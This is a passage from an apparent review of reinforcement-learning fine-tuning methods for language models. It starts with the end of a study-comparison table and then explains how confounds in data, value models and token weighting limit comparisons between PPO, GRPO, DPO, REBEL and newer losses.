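| Reddy and colleagues | Phi-2, Llama 3B | Bias prompts | Learned from model ratings | Shared learning rate | No spread reported | Reward spread | GRPO least toxic, mixed on stereotypes |
| Lian | Qwen, 1.5B | Countdown | Verifier | One setting at a time | No spread reported | KL, entropy, accuracy | DAPO best without dynamic sampling |
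| Khatri and colleagues | Mostly 8B | Mathematics | Verifier | Extensive | Few repeats | Accuracy as compute grows | CISPO and GSPO above DAPO |

PPO and GRPO use the same kind of clip, so comparing them does not show what clipping does. A difference in stability may come from group normalisation, but GRPO also removes the value model and often moves the reference penalty from the reward to the loss. PPO's failures in these studies could therefore come from poor value estimates, and a developer who tuned the value model might not see those failures.

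Comparisons with DPO usually mix the effect of its loss with that of its data. Reddy and colleagues partly separated the two by testing online DPO, which trains on pairs of the policy's own new responses. It barely improved on the starting model and did worse than IPO on fixed pairs, so new responses alone were not enough to produce GRPO's gains. But the fixed pairs included completions from much stronger models, so the quality of the examples differed too. REBEL's comparison with iterative DPO separates the effect of the loss better, because both methods used the same procedure and reward model. REBEL's squared loss did better in that comparison.

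The Output Reset and ScaleRL comparisons come closest to testing the update rule, because they replace the loss and keep most of the training set-up. In the PPO runs with Output Reset, the gain could come from the smoother limit, from ignoring the advantage's size, or from a different balance between the policy loss and the other terms. *OR Else* proposes multiplying the squared loss by the size of the advantage, which would help to separate these explanations, but does not test it. ScaleRL's comparison is much larger and shows that the choice of loss can change the final accuracy. However, CISPO and GSPO differ from DAPO in both how they weight tokens and where they set limits. ScaleRL's rewards also came from a verifier, so it does not show which loss would be most stable with a noisy model of human preferences.
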